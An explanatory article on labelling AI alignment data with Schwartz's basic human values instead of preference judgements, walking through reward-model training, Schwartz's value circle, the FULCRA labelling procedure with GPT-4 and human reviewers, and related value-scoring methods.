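# Labelling alignment data with basic human values instead of preference judgements

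## Preference data and the theory of basic values

Aligning a language model means training it to behave as people want. Developers usually do much of this with preference judgements, records of which of two responses to the same prompt someone found better, usually without the reason. A smaller line of research labels each response with the basic human values it supports or opposes, such as security, tradition or benevolence, and then trains the model to follow chosen priorities among those values. The list of values most often comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

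To illustrate the difference, suppose a student asks a chatbot how to spend her two-week winter break. Her parents expect her home for both weeks, but her friends have rented a mountain cabin for the second. Response A tells her to stay home the whole time because her family looks forward to the visit all year. It adds that her parents pay her rent, so keeping them happy protects that money. Response B tells her to go to the cabin because the holiday is hers to plan and she has never skied. It also advises her to tell her parents early and kindly.

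| | Response A (stay home) | Response B (go to the cabin) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference judgement | better | worse |
| Value label | benevolence +1, tradition +1, conformity +1, power +1, stimulation −1 | self-direction +1, stimulation +1, hedonism +1, conformity −1, tradition −1 |

A preference judgement records that response A won, but not why. Value labels show which values each response argues for. To choose which response a model should give, someone still has to decide how much weight values such as tradition or stimulation deserve, because the labels do not include those weights. A value label can be written as a value vector, which has ten numbers, one per basic value, with zeros for the values the response does not touch.

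### From a choice to a training signal

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, offers a recent example of how researchers collect preference judgements. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They could add a note explaining their choice. After removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour, the researchers kept 821 of 972 judgements, from 87 people.

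A reward model then learns to reproduce such choices. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response. Training pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones, and the standard loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any difference in scores into a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that one item beats the other. If Response A is the preferred response and the reward model scores it one point above Response B, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.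 If the model instead scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31. Scoring A three points above B gives a loss of 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

With many annotators, if a share p of them prefers A, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = p, so the gap settles at log(p/(1 − p)). A 70–30 split in favour of A gives a gap of about 0.85, whatever the annotators' reasons for their votes.

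Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished reward model to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser, typically proximal policy optimisation, makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) states the objective as expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. It is needed because the score only approximates what people want, and a model optimised too strongly for it drifts into text that scores well but that people don't like. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to a wide range of user requests at OpenAI, and the method became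 widely known with ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which Lambert places between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It keeps the pairwise loss but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. The language model therefore defines an implicit reward model, which *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses for further training.

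Neither method depends on where the pairs come from, and either a human or an AI annotator can choose between the responses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, run DPO on pairs in which the "preferred" response strongly expresses a given value, such as tradition, and the "rejected" one does not. Preference judgements and value labels therefore differ in what the data records, but much of the training process can stay the same.

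### One label, opposite reasons

Suppose two annotators both choose Response A for the student. One is thinking of the parents, who would be hurt, and the other is thinking of the rent. In Schwartz's theory, the first annotator acts on benevolence and the second on power, which includes control over money, and these are opposing values. The data records the same preference for both annotators, so the reward model learns to favour responses like A without any indication of whether they chose it for its appeal to family feeling or its appeal to self-interest.

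Survey researchers faced the problem of inferring values from opinions long before AI developers did. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) discusses a widely used questionnaire that asks people to choose the most important goals for their country. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could give the same answer. Because several values can motivate one opinion, Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from answers to specific questions, and says that doing so requires many questions across many areas of life.

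Researchers can ask annotators for their reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gave them a menu of five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The two annotators above would probably both tick "more helpful". The study also did not clearly establish a link between picking the same reason and agreeing on the choice (p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

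A value label on Response A would show both benevolence and power. It would not show which annotator cared about which value, because it describes the response rather than the person judging it. But it would allow a target that raises benevolence and lowers power. Under that target, a response that made the argument about the parents and left out the rent would score higher than Response A.

### Schwartz's ten values

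Schwartz defines basic values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude or norm usually concerns a particular action or object. He derives the values from needs that every human group has to meet: biological needs, coordinated interaction, and the group's survival. He therefore expects people everywhere to recognise the same values but rank them differently.

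Each basic value gathers a handful of value items, the concrete goals or qualities that people rate in a questionnaire.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Some value items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, choosing own goals |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
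| Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life, self-indulgence |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambitious, capable |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | social order, family security |
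| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset or harm others or break norms | politeness, honouring parents and elders |
| Conservation | Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | helpful, honest, loyal |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | social justice, protecting the environment |

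The rows follow the order of the value circle, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. (In the original drawing, tradition lies outside conformity, toward the rim.) Neighbouring values are compatible, so a person can pursue both in one action, while values far apart tend to conflict. *Basic Human Values* (Schwartz) gives the example of achievement, which goes well with power but often obstructs benevolence, because someone busy with their own success has less to give to people who need help. Stimulation undermines tradition in the same way, which is the conflict in the student's dilemma. However, positions on the circle are only a rough guide to how strongly two values conflict. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) points out that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite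 another is not always the one it conflicts with most.

Most actions affect several values at once. Going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz holds that the trade-off among these values guides what a person does. The circle also predicts that if an attitude is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around it. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with tradition and conformity and positively with hedonism and universalism, roughly as the circle predicts.

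Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which can be divided into as many bands as is useful. Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. Self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action. Universalism split into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protection of nature. Power, security, conformity and benevolence each split into two, and humility and face (the wish to keep up one's public image) became separate values. Finer divisions can reveal important differences that a single score, such as one for security, would hide. In earlier data from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it.

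### Measuring a person's priorities

Schwartz developed two questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people pick the most and least important of 57 abstract items as anchors, then rate the items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces the abstract items with short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and respondents say how similar each person is to them. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the European Social Survey uses the shortest.

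Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually compare each score with the same person's other scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for instance, gave the 57-item version to 959 people in the United States and scored each of the 19 values relative to the respondent's own average. The result is a value profile, which shows a person's or group's priorities among the values.

These instruments separate the values less cleanly than the table above might suggest. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that all ten values were distinct in 30% of the 49 samples that took the Schwartz Value Survey, 79% of the 71 that took the 21-item portraits, and 80% of the 90 that took the newest version. The comparison is not quite fair, because the samples for the 21-item version were larger and came from richer countries. When the ten values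 were not all distinct, usually two neighbouring values had merged. Since this happens even in questionnaires written to keep the values apart, we should expect it to happen when people label a chatbot's advice.

The theory describes priorities without specifying which are right. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stress that its values are "not inherently good or bad", so whether a response supports power or benevolence does not determine whether the response is good or bad.

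### The case against "helpful, honest and harmless"

Developers have mostly defined their alignment goals in terms other than basic values. The best-known goal is that models should be helpful, honest and harmless, and safety datasets spell it out as lists of risks such as hate speech, privacy violation or drug abuse. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which labelled some 20,000 model responses with Schwartz's values, makes three criticisms of such goals.

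They argue that existing alignment goals are unclear because the principles fit a limited number of scenarios and can conflict with one another, whereas a goal should represent what people value precisely and comprehensively. They also consider these goals hard to adapt, because a list of risks reflects the problems noticed so far, usually within one culture, and gives little help when norms shift or a new kind of harm appears. Finally, they argue that the goals lack transparency, because a verdict of "unsafe" does not connect a model's behaviour with any underlying motive that a person could inspect and correct. Basic values are supposed to do better in all three respects, because ten dimensions combine to describe any human aim, different weights express different cultures, and the priorities behind each response are visible.

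The adaptability argument is the most convincing of these, since a set of weights is easier to change than a catalogue of harms. The clarity argument is weaker because Schwartz's values also conflict, and the circle largely shows how. The theory predicts where conflicts will arise, which is useful but does not resolve them. It also combines two values that the old formula separates, which matters for chatbots. "Helpful" and "honest" are both value items under benevolence, so they share one entry in a vector of ten numbers, and a response that helps by telling a comforting lie could both raise and lower that entry.

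An advantage of preference judgements is that they can reflect considerations missing from any list of values. An annotator might choose Response B because it is shorter, or because it tells the student when to speak to her parents. She might find the remark about rent tactless. These reasons can affect her choice even if she cannot explain them. Lambert traces RLHF to problems whose goals are hard to specify in this way, and refers to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". He also describes preference training as largely a matter of style. If that is right, a model trained on value labels alone would have to learn style from another source.

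A preference judgement can reflect anything an annotator values, but in practice it may reflect little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no preference and answer because the task requires it, while others form one on the spot from whatever features stand out. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the study tested models only on pairs where a participant had rated one response much better. The sample is small, and random inconsistency averages out over a large dataset. Preferences formed on the spot are harder to dismiss, because if the same feature usually stands out, such as length, more data will only train the reward model to score it highly.

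## Turning a response into a value vector: the FULCRA procedure

A value label also depends on someone's reading of a response, so it could be as unreliable as a preference formed on the spot. Yao and colleagues published the definitions, prompts and pay rates behind their dataset, FULCRA, so readers can follow a response through almost every step of the labelling.

GPT-4 reads each response under five different prompts and marks the value items that the response supports or opposes. The item labels from each reading become a value vector. A majority vote combines the five readings, and people trained in psychology correct the responses on which the readings disagree most. The researchers can then train a value evaluator on the resulting vectors and use its predictions as the reward in their alignment method, BaseAlign.

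Earlier datasets built on Schwartz's theory mostly labelled text written by people, such as online discussion posts. Yao and colleagues wanted to label what language models write, especially when safety is at stake. They also decided against giving models Schwartz's questionnaires, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

### Where the questions and responses come from

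Most of the questions are adversarial, written to tempt a model into a harmful answer. The researchers sampled about 8,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, to cover every type of risk in it. Another 1,700 come from *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey of ways to evaluate alignment.

Questions like these often involve security or conformity but rarely hedonism or stimulation. To fill the gap, the researchers had GPT-4 write 6,000 more. GPT-4 first proposed 15 topics for each basic value, such as "Sensory Pleasures" and "Leisure Activities" for hedonism. It then wrote each question from a random combination of topic, perspective and format. The perspective could be the user's own experience, someone else's situation, or a character for the model to play. The formats included choices, hypothetical scenarios and unfinished stories, because more direct questions tended to produce neutral descriptions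 that revealed little about values. One resulting question was whether someone should accept long hours for better pay, or earn less and have more leisure.

FULCRA contains about 20,000 responses to 16,000 questions. For some BeaverTails questions, it has two responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and the BeaverTails record of which was better. These responses have both a preference judgement and value labels, so researchers can train on either kind of label and compare the results. The other responses come from a wider range of models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

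Even with the additions, about three-fifths of the questions are adversarial. This suits safety research but makes the dataset a poor sample of what people ask chatbots. It also means most examples of hedonism and stimulation probably come from questions GPT-4 wrote to elicit those values, which may express them more plainly than ordinary requests do.

### The value items

Yao and colleagues could have asked GPT-4 directly whether a response supports security. They asked about value items instead, because "have no debts" or "have family security" is easier to recognise in a text than a broad motivational goal. Each item gets one of three labels:

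- **Opposed (−1):** the response opposes or undermines the item.
- **No connection (0):** the response has no obvious connection with the item.
- **Aligned (+1):** the response clearly aligns with the item, or the item mainly guides the response.

The paper refers to 58 items, but the published prompt has only 54. Three of the missing items (meaning in life, self-respect and inner harmony) do not clearly belong to any one basic value, so the researchers ignored them. The fourth is wisdom, which they list under universalism in their mapping but omit from the prompt. The remaining items belong to the ten values as follows.

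| Basic value | Number of items in the prompt | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 7 | creative, curious, freedom of thought, choosing own goals, independent, freedom of action, privacy |
| Stimulation | 3 | exciting life, varied life, daring |
| Hedonism | 3 | pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent |
| Achievement | 5 | ambitious, successful, capable, influential, intellectual |
| Power | 5 | authority, social power, wealth, social recognition, public image |
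| Security | 7 | sense of belonging, good health, no debts, neat and tidy, family security, safe country, stable society |
| Conformity | 8 | social norms, obedient, self-disciplined, moderate, polite, honouring parents and elders, humble, accepting one's portion in life |
| Tradition | 2 | respecting traditions, religious faith |
| Benevolence | 7 | helpful, honest, forgiving, true friendship, mature love, responsible, loyalty to friends |
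| Universalism | 7 | equality, social justice, world at peace, protecting the environment, harmony with nature, world of beauty, broadminded |

The researchers partly devised this grouping themselves. They drew on a taxonomy by Kiesel and colleagues, which combines Schwartz's theory with three other lists of values, as *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) explains. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) presents that taxonomy as 54 values in 20 categories, so the researchers had to make some decisions about where items belong to reduce it to Schwartz's ten.

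Some of those decisions affect the labels. Schwartz counts "humble" as part of tradition, but FULCRA puts it under conformity. If a response advises someone to be modest about a promotion, FULCRA's mapping would raise conformity and leave tradition at zero. Tradition has only two items left and conformity has eight, so a response has fewer ways to register on tradition. An item's definition can also be narrower than its name. The prompt defines "observing social norms" as doing so to protect one's "face", or reputation. A response that tells someone to obey the law for other people's sake fits the item's name but not its definition.

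### Five prompts for the same task

The prompts present the model that wrote the response as a person called Bob. GPT-4 must identify the values that guide Bob's responses, using definitions of the ten values and the items, a set of guidelines, and human-written worked examples. It reasons step by step, selects the items that the response most prominently reflects or opposes, and briefly justifies each label with evidence from the dialogue. The question serves only as context, so a response that refuses to help with a crime should get credit for refusing, however harmful the question was.

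The main text describes two labels for the selected items, opposed and aligned, but the published prompt has four: "opposed" and three grades of support, which are "relevant, not a major focus", "important", and "of supreme importance". The final vector allows only +1 for support, and Yao and colleagues do not explain how they convert the three grades. "Important" and "of supreme importance" plainly correspond to +1. The weakest grade is less obvious, because it covers responses that only "somewhat" align with a value, whereas the definition of +1 requires clear alignment. Counting it as +1 rather than 0 would add many minor values to the vectors.

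GPT-4's answers vary from run to run and with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers repeat the task in five versions:

- **Multilabel:** GPT-4 picks out all the relevant items from the full list at once, and any item it leaves out gets 0.
- **Multiple label sets:** GPT-4 labels half the list at a time. One half contains the items for openness to change and self-enhancement, and the other contains those for conservation and self-transcendence.
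- **Sequential:** GPT-4 goes through all 54 items in order and gives a label to each, including those with no connection.
- **Role-playing:** GPT-4 takes the role of an expert in psychology and sociology who knows Schwartz's theory.
- **Reordering:** GPT-4 receives the items in a different order, in case their position affects its judgement.

The researchers split the list because related values tend to occur together and because they could then choose more relevant examples for each half. However, the split also separates the main opposing groups on the value circle, openness to change from conservation and self-enhancement from self-transcendence. When a response trades freedom for safety, GPT-4 checks for the freedom items in one call and the safety items in another. This might help it detect a value that a stronger opposing value would otherwise overshadow, but it might also lead it to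 identify values too readily in each half.

### From items to a vector: the phone tracker

The prompts include a worked example of labelling. A user asks how to put a tracker on their daughter's phone. The assistant agrees at once and recommends an app that will track her movements and activities. It explains that installing the app requires access to the phone, and that the parent can also use the app to find the phone and reset it remotely.

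The example labels four items and marks the other 50 as unconnected:

| Value item | Label in the prompt | Reason | Basic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be independent | opposed | the tracker could limit the daughter's autonomy | Self-direction |
| Have freedom of action | opposed | the parent could limit and monitor what she does | Self-direction |
| Have privacy | opposed | the response endorses a way to infringe on her privacy | Self-direction |
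| Have family security | of supreme importance | the response puts the family's safety above her privacy | Security |

The published example stops at the items, but the mapping implies the rest. Self-direction has three opposed items and no supported ones, so it becomes −1. Security has one supported item and becomes +1. In the order of the value circle, from self-direction to universalism, the vector is

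(−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The vector is a reasonable summary of the response, which does trade the daughter's freedom for safety, but it omits much of the detail. Someone who sees only the vector cannot tell that privacy was at stake, or that family security is central to the response under GPT-4's instructions. A response that told a teenager to give up her chosen career for a stable job could have the same vector.

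The item labels also combine two points of view, since the privacy is the daughter's and the concern for the family's safety is presumably the parent's. A tracker also gives the parent control over the daughter. The prompt's definition of social power includes controlling others, yet the example marks that item as unconnected. Another careful reader could label it as supported and give power a +1. GPT-4 sees this example before labelling other responses, so the example may influence how GPT-4 labels power in similar cases.

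### When items under one value conflict

The phone tracker is an easy case because all the marked items under each value have the same label. Suppose the response also told the parent to hide the app and lie about it, so that the daughter wouldn't worry. GPT-4 might then mark "honest" as opposed and "helpful" as supported, both of which belong to benevolence. Adding the labels would give benevolence a 0, the same score as a response that has nothing to do with benevolence. A rule that any opposition outweighs support would instead give −1. A developer who wanted to discourage well-meant lies would prefer −1, because a 0 would hide them.

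Yao and colleagues say that the item labels can be converted to the higher levels, but they give no rule for resolving conflicts in either the published paper or the preprint. The project leader's web page, *Value Compass*, links to FULCRA's paper and data but not to any code for it. If the data include the item labels, anyone could work out the rule by comparing those labels with the final vectors.

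*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives an explicit rule, though it scores people's survey answers rather than model responses. Several models vote on which of Schwartz's values each question in the World Values Survey relates to, and a person's score for a value is the mean of their normalised answers to the related questions. Averaging FULCRA's items in the same way would give the phone tracker −3/7, or about −0.43, for self-direction, and 1/7, or about 0.14, for security. A mean reflects how many items a response touches, but it understates a strong commitment to one item, since family security could never add more than a seventh of a point to the security score. Rounding these means to the nearest whole number would turn both scores to 0, so FULCRA's three-way labels need some other rule.

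### Combining five readings

Each of the five prompts produces its own annotation of the response. For every basic value, the final label is the one that most of the annotations share. In the preprint of November 2023, which described a first version with 5,000 responses, Yao and colleagues wrote this as

vᵢ = the label l in {−1, 0, +1} that maximises Σⱼ I(vᵢʲ = l)

where vᵢʲ is the label that annotation j gives to value i, and I is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't. The annotations in this formula are vectors of ten numbers, which suggests that the items become basic values before the vote.

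The result can depend on whether the vote takes place before or after the items are converted to basic values. Suppose two of five annotations mark a response as supporting family security, two as supporting a sense of belonging, and one as supporting a stable society. If the vote is on items, "no connection" wins for each item and security ends up at 0. If the items are converted first, all five annotations give security +1, so the final score is +1. Voting on basic values is therefore better at detecting a theme that GPT-4 identifies every time but under different items, though the final +1 may not correspond to any particular item on which the annotations agree.

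The researchers then calculate a disagreement score, θ:

θ = (1/5) Σⱼ Σᵢ |vᵢʲ − vᵢ|

The FULCRA procedure measures disagreement among a response's five annotations with a score, θ. For each annotation, it sums the absolute differences from the voted label across the ten values, and θ is the average of the five sums. The paper calls θ a "variance", and a higher value means more disagreement. Responses with θ above 0.8 go to human annotators.

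The table shows how the calculation might go for the phone tracker, using invented votes. It leaves out six values that are 0 in all five annotations.

| Prompt | Self-direction | Power | Security | Benevolence | Difference from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilabel | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple label sets | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequential | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Role-playing | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
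| Reordering | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Majority vote** | **−1** | **0** | **+1** | **0** | **total: 4** |

Four one-point differences give θ = 4/5 = 0.8, which is not above the threshold, so the vector enters the dataset without review. If the reordered prompt had also given benevolence +1, the vote would have stayed the same, but the differences would have totalled five. θ would then have been 1.0, and the response would have gone to the annotators.

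Because the score is a sum, it can miss serious disagreements. Suppose three annotations label a response as supporting security, two label it as opposing security, and all five agree on everything else. Those two are each two points away from the vote, so the total is four and the response passes. If instead each annotation differs from the others by one point on a different value, every label has a majority of at least four to one, but the total is five and the response goes to review. Also checking how close the vote was on each value would catch the disagreement about security.

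Five votes over three labels can also tie, splitting 2–2–1. If the tie is between +1 and −1, the differences on that value alone add up to five, whichever label wins, so people will always review the response. A tie between 0 and +1, with one vote for −1, adds only three or four points and can pass without human review. The label then depends on how the researchers broke the tie, which they do not explain. If their software took the first winner in the order −1, 0, +1, a tie between 0 and +1 would become 0 and a tie between −1 and 0 would become −1, making opposition slightly easier to record than support.

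In the preprint, Yao and colleagues also divided the score by |v| and set the threshold at 0.6. They did not define |v|, but if it is the number of values with a nonzero label, a response that touched five values could have 15 points of disagreement without being sent for human review. The published version allows four points regardless of how many values the response touches. This sends more of the complicated responses to human reviewers, which seems sensible because a single overall reading is hardest to justify for them.

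Voting works well against random errors, but all five annotations come from GPT-4. If the model consistently misreads a value, it will probably do so under every prompt, and the disagreement score will be low. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), from the same project, describes a related weakness in strong proprietary models, which are biased toward common values and so adapt poorly to diverse value systems. The benchmarks use a large model to find value concepts in a response and a smaller, specially trained one to match those concepts to values.

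*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) instead uses two models to label each text, keeps the text only if both choose the same main value, and then selects the 100 highest-scoring texts for each of the ten values. This reduces the risk that one model's biases determine the labels, although two models can still make the same mistake. It also discards ambiguous texts. FULCRA keeps them and has people resolve the ones it detects, which is more useful for training an evaluator that must handle ambiguous responses.

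### Human correction and its cost

Three annotators review each response above the threshold. Yao and colleagues required annotators to have at least a master's degree in psychology or a related social science and to have studied Schwartz's theory during their education. A vendor recruited them, and the researchers trained them to apply the theory consistently to model responses.

The three annotators see the response with GPT-4's combined labels and revise them. Their consensus becomes the final vector, though the researchers do not specify what happens if the three cannot agree. This saves a lot of work, but it can also anchor the annotators to GPT-4's labels. Someone who would never have thought of the value "achievement" may accept it because GPT-4 has already suggested it and it seems plausible. Agreement among the three is then partly agreement with GPT-4, which affects how much weight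 the paper's agreement figures deserve.

Each annotator reviews 25 to 30 responses an hour and earns $14 an hour, so one review costs 47 to 56 cents, and the three reviews of each response cost about $1.40 to $1.70. At this pace, annotators have 2 to 2.4 minutes per response. That is enough time to read a short answer and correct some labels, but an annotator who judged all 54 items separately would have less than three seconds for each.

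The researchers report that GPT-4 generated most of the annotations, but not how many responses the annotators reviewed. Reviewing all 20,000 would have taken 2,000 to 2,400 hours and cost about $28,000 to $34,000, or around $3,000 for each 10% of the dataset. These figures exclude GPT-4's fees. The prompt that splits the items into two sets requires two calls, so each response needs six calls, or about 120,000 for the whole dataset.

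These sums are modest for a large company, but Yao and colleagues still considered annotation too slow and expensive for FULCRA to quickly reach the size of existing preference datasets. They describe the task as "knowledge-intensive, time-intensive and ambiguous". They also want future annotators to come from more cultures and countries. The current annotators' training helps them apply Schwartz's definitions, but people who haven't studied the theory might see different values in the same response.

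## Other forms of value label: audits, graded scores, rankings and texts written to order

People with postgraduate training need to check FULCRA's labels, which record whether a response supports or opposes a value but not how strongly. Some researchers have instead labelled existing preference data, or measured the strength of a value on a finer scale. Others have asked a model to write a text that expresses a chosen value, so that the text doesn't need labelling afterwards.

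### Auditing existing preference data

Developers already hold hundreds of thousands of preference judgements, and it would be useful to know which values these contain. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined three public datasets in *Value Imprint*. The largest is Anthropic's hh-rlhf, from which they took both the preferred and the rejected responses. From OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, they took only the first answer to each question, whether or not it was preferred. The third dataset, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, contains instructions with GPT-4's answers.

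They made their own list of values instead of using Schwartz's. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", narrowed 2,326 papers to the 120 most relevant to AI, and sorted the main value in each paper into seven categories. They acknowledge that the list is mainly Western. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf. On 200 texts that all five labelled independently, their agreement was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

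A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, was trained on these labels and then used to label all three datasets. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its picks for that category that are correct.

| Category | A request in this category | Share of hand-labelled texts | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
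| Information seeking | where to get a flu vaccination | 37.0% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | which branch of the military is largest | 30.8% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | robbing a dentist | 9.5% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | insulting an ethnic group | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | coping with anxiety around people | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | losing ten pounds quickly | 5.9% | 0.649 |
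| Justice, human and animal rights | buying a slave | 3.1% | 0.883 |

Overall accuracy was about 80%, and people who checked 500 classifications judged 84% correct. Justice is the rarest category but has the best score, so the two weak scores are more likely due to vocabulary than to a shortage of examples, which is Obi and colleagues' explanation. Requests about slavery or hitting a dog are easy to recognise, whereas a request about losing weight looks much like any other request for practical information.

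Wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in all three datasets. Together with information seeking, it accounted for about 66% of hh-rlhf, 84% of WebGPT and 93% of Alpaca. Justice accounted for 1.8%, 0.04% and 0.17% respectively. The WebGPT figure is about eight texts out of 19,578, too few to trust when the classifier makes this many errors and was trained only on hh-rlhf. But the broad finding is probably right, so much of the effort of relabelling old data with Schwartz's values would produce nearly empty labels. An answer about the size of the army, for example, would have a vector of nearly all zeros. Even among requests for personal advice in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a tension between values in only 25%.

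The value categories had almost identical shares in the preferred and rejected responses in hh-rlhf. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the preferred texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. This is weak evidence that annotators' choices had little to do with values, because the method could hardly have detected a connection. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, and the category mostly depends on the request. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, and the two texts in a pair are identical up to the final reply. If the software cut off the end of long texts, as such software usually does, the classifier often read the same words for both.

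The categories also don't show whether a response supports or opposes a value. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the reply that annotators preferred suggested calling women "Wombo", yet the researchers had filed the exchange under civility and tolerance. The audit did find some preferred responses that nobody should train on. An audit of this kind can also show what a dataset covers, but not which of two responses does more for a given value.

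### Rating strength on a scale

A simple way to record strength is to ask a model for a number. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a short scale on which 1 means a value is central to a text, 0.5 means there is a partial signal, and 0 means the value is irrelevant, with no score for opposition. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer scale in *VALUEFLOW*, asking several models to rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values from −10 for strong opposition to +10 for strong support.

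The ratings were unstable. For 48% of the items, the sign changed between models, with one rating the text as support and another as opposition. The average gap between the highest and lowest rating of the same text was 7.1 points, about a third of the 21-step scale, and a scale this fine is of little use if the choice of model can move a text that far. Rewording the prompt moved a rating by 3.6 points on average.

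*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* has a model rank the three values that a text most clearly expresses, instead of assigning numbers. The ranking shows which value the text expresses most clearly, which a FULCRA vector with several +1s cannot. But the model must name three values even when the text expresses only one, and the ranking does not show whether the text supports or opposes them.

### Ranking texts against one another

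Kim and colleagues found that models' judgements agree much more closely when the models pick which of two texts better supports a value than when they score each text. They therefore built a database of texts whose scores come only from comparisons. It covers 32 values from four theories: Schwartz's, moral foundations theory (which includes care, loyalty and sanctity), the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, and Karel Vasak's three generations of human rights.

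For each value, they gathered up to 10,000 texts, with roughly equal numbers supporting and opposing it. They compared each text about 30 times with others drawn at random, using five models as judges. As with reward models, the Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, but here a text's score, θ, measures how strongly it supports the value. The method essentially collects preference data one value at a time. For benevolence, for example, the judge picks the text that supports benevolence more, even if the other text is better overall.

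Software finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons and rescales them to run from −10 to +10. Seven models then check whether each score is plausible. If at least two flag a score as implausible, people rate the text again, and the final score is the average of the old score and theirs. On benevolence, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scored +8.5, while a sentence about not helping an old lady up scored −7.5.

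To score a new response, a judge model, Gemma 3, ranks it among five texts from the database that are spread across the scale. These texts serve as anchors. The judge does this three times with different anchors. Ranking six texts at once calls for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, with the top text chosen from all six, the next from the remaining five, and so on:

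P(ranking) = Πⱼ exp(θⱼ) / (sum of exp(θ) over the texts not yet ranked)

For example, if three texts have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks top with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so that order has a probability of 0.49. The anchors keep their known scores, and the software finds the response score that makes the three observed rankings most likely. If the advice to stay home for the winter break always ranked above an anchor at +3 for tradition and below one at +7, it would get a score between the two.

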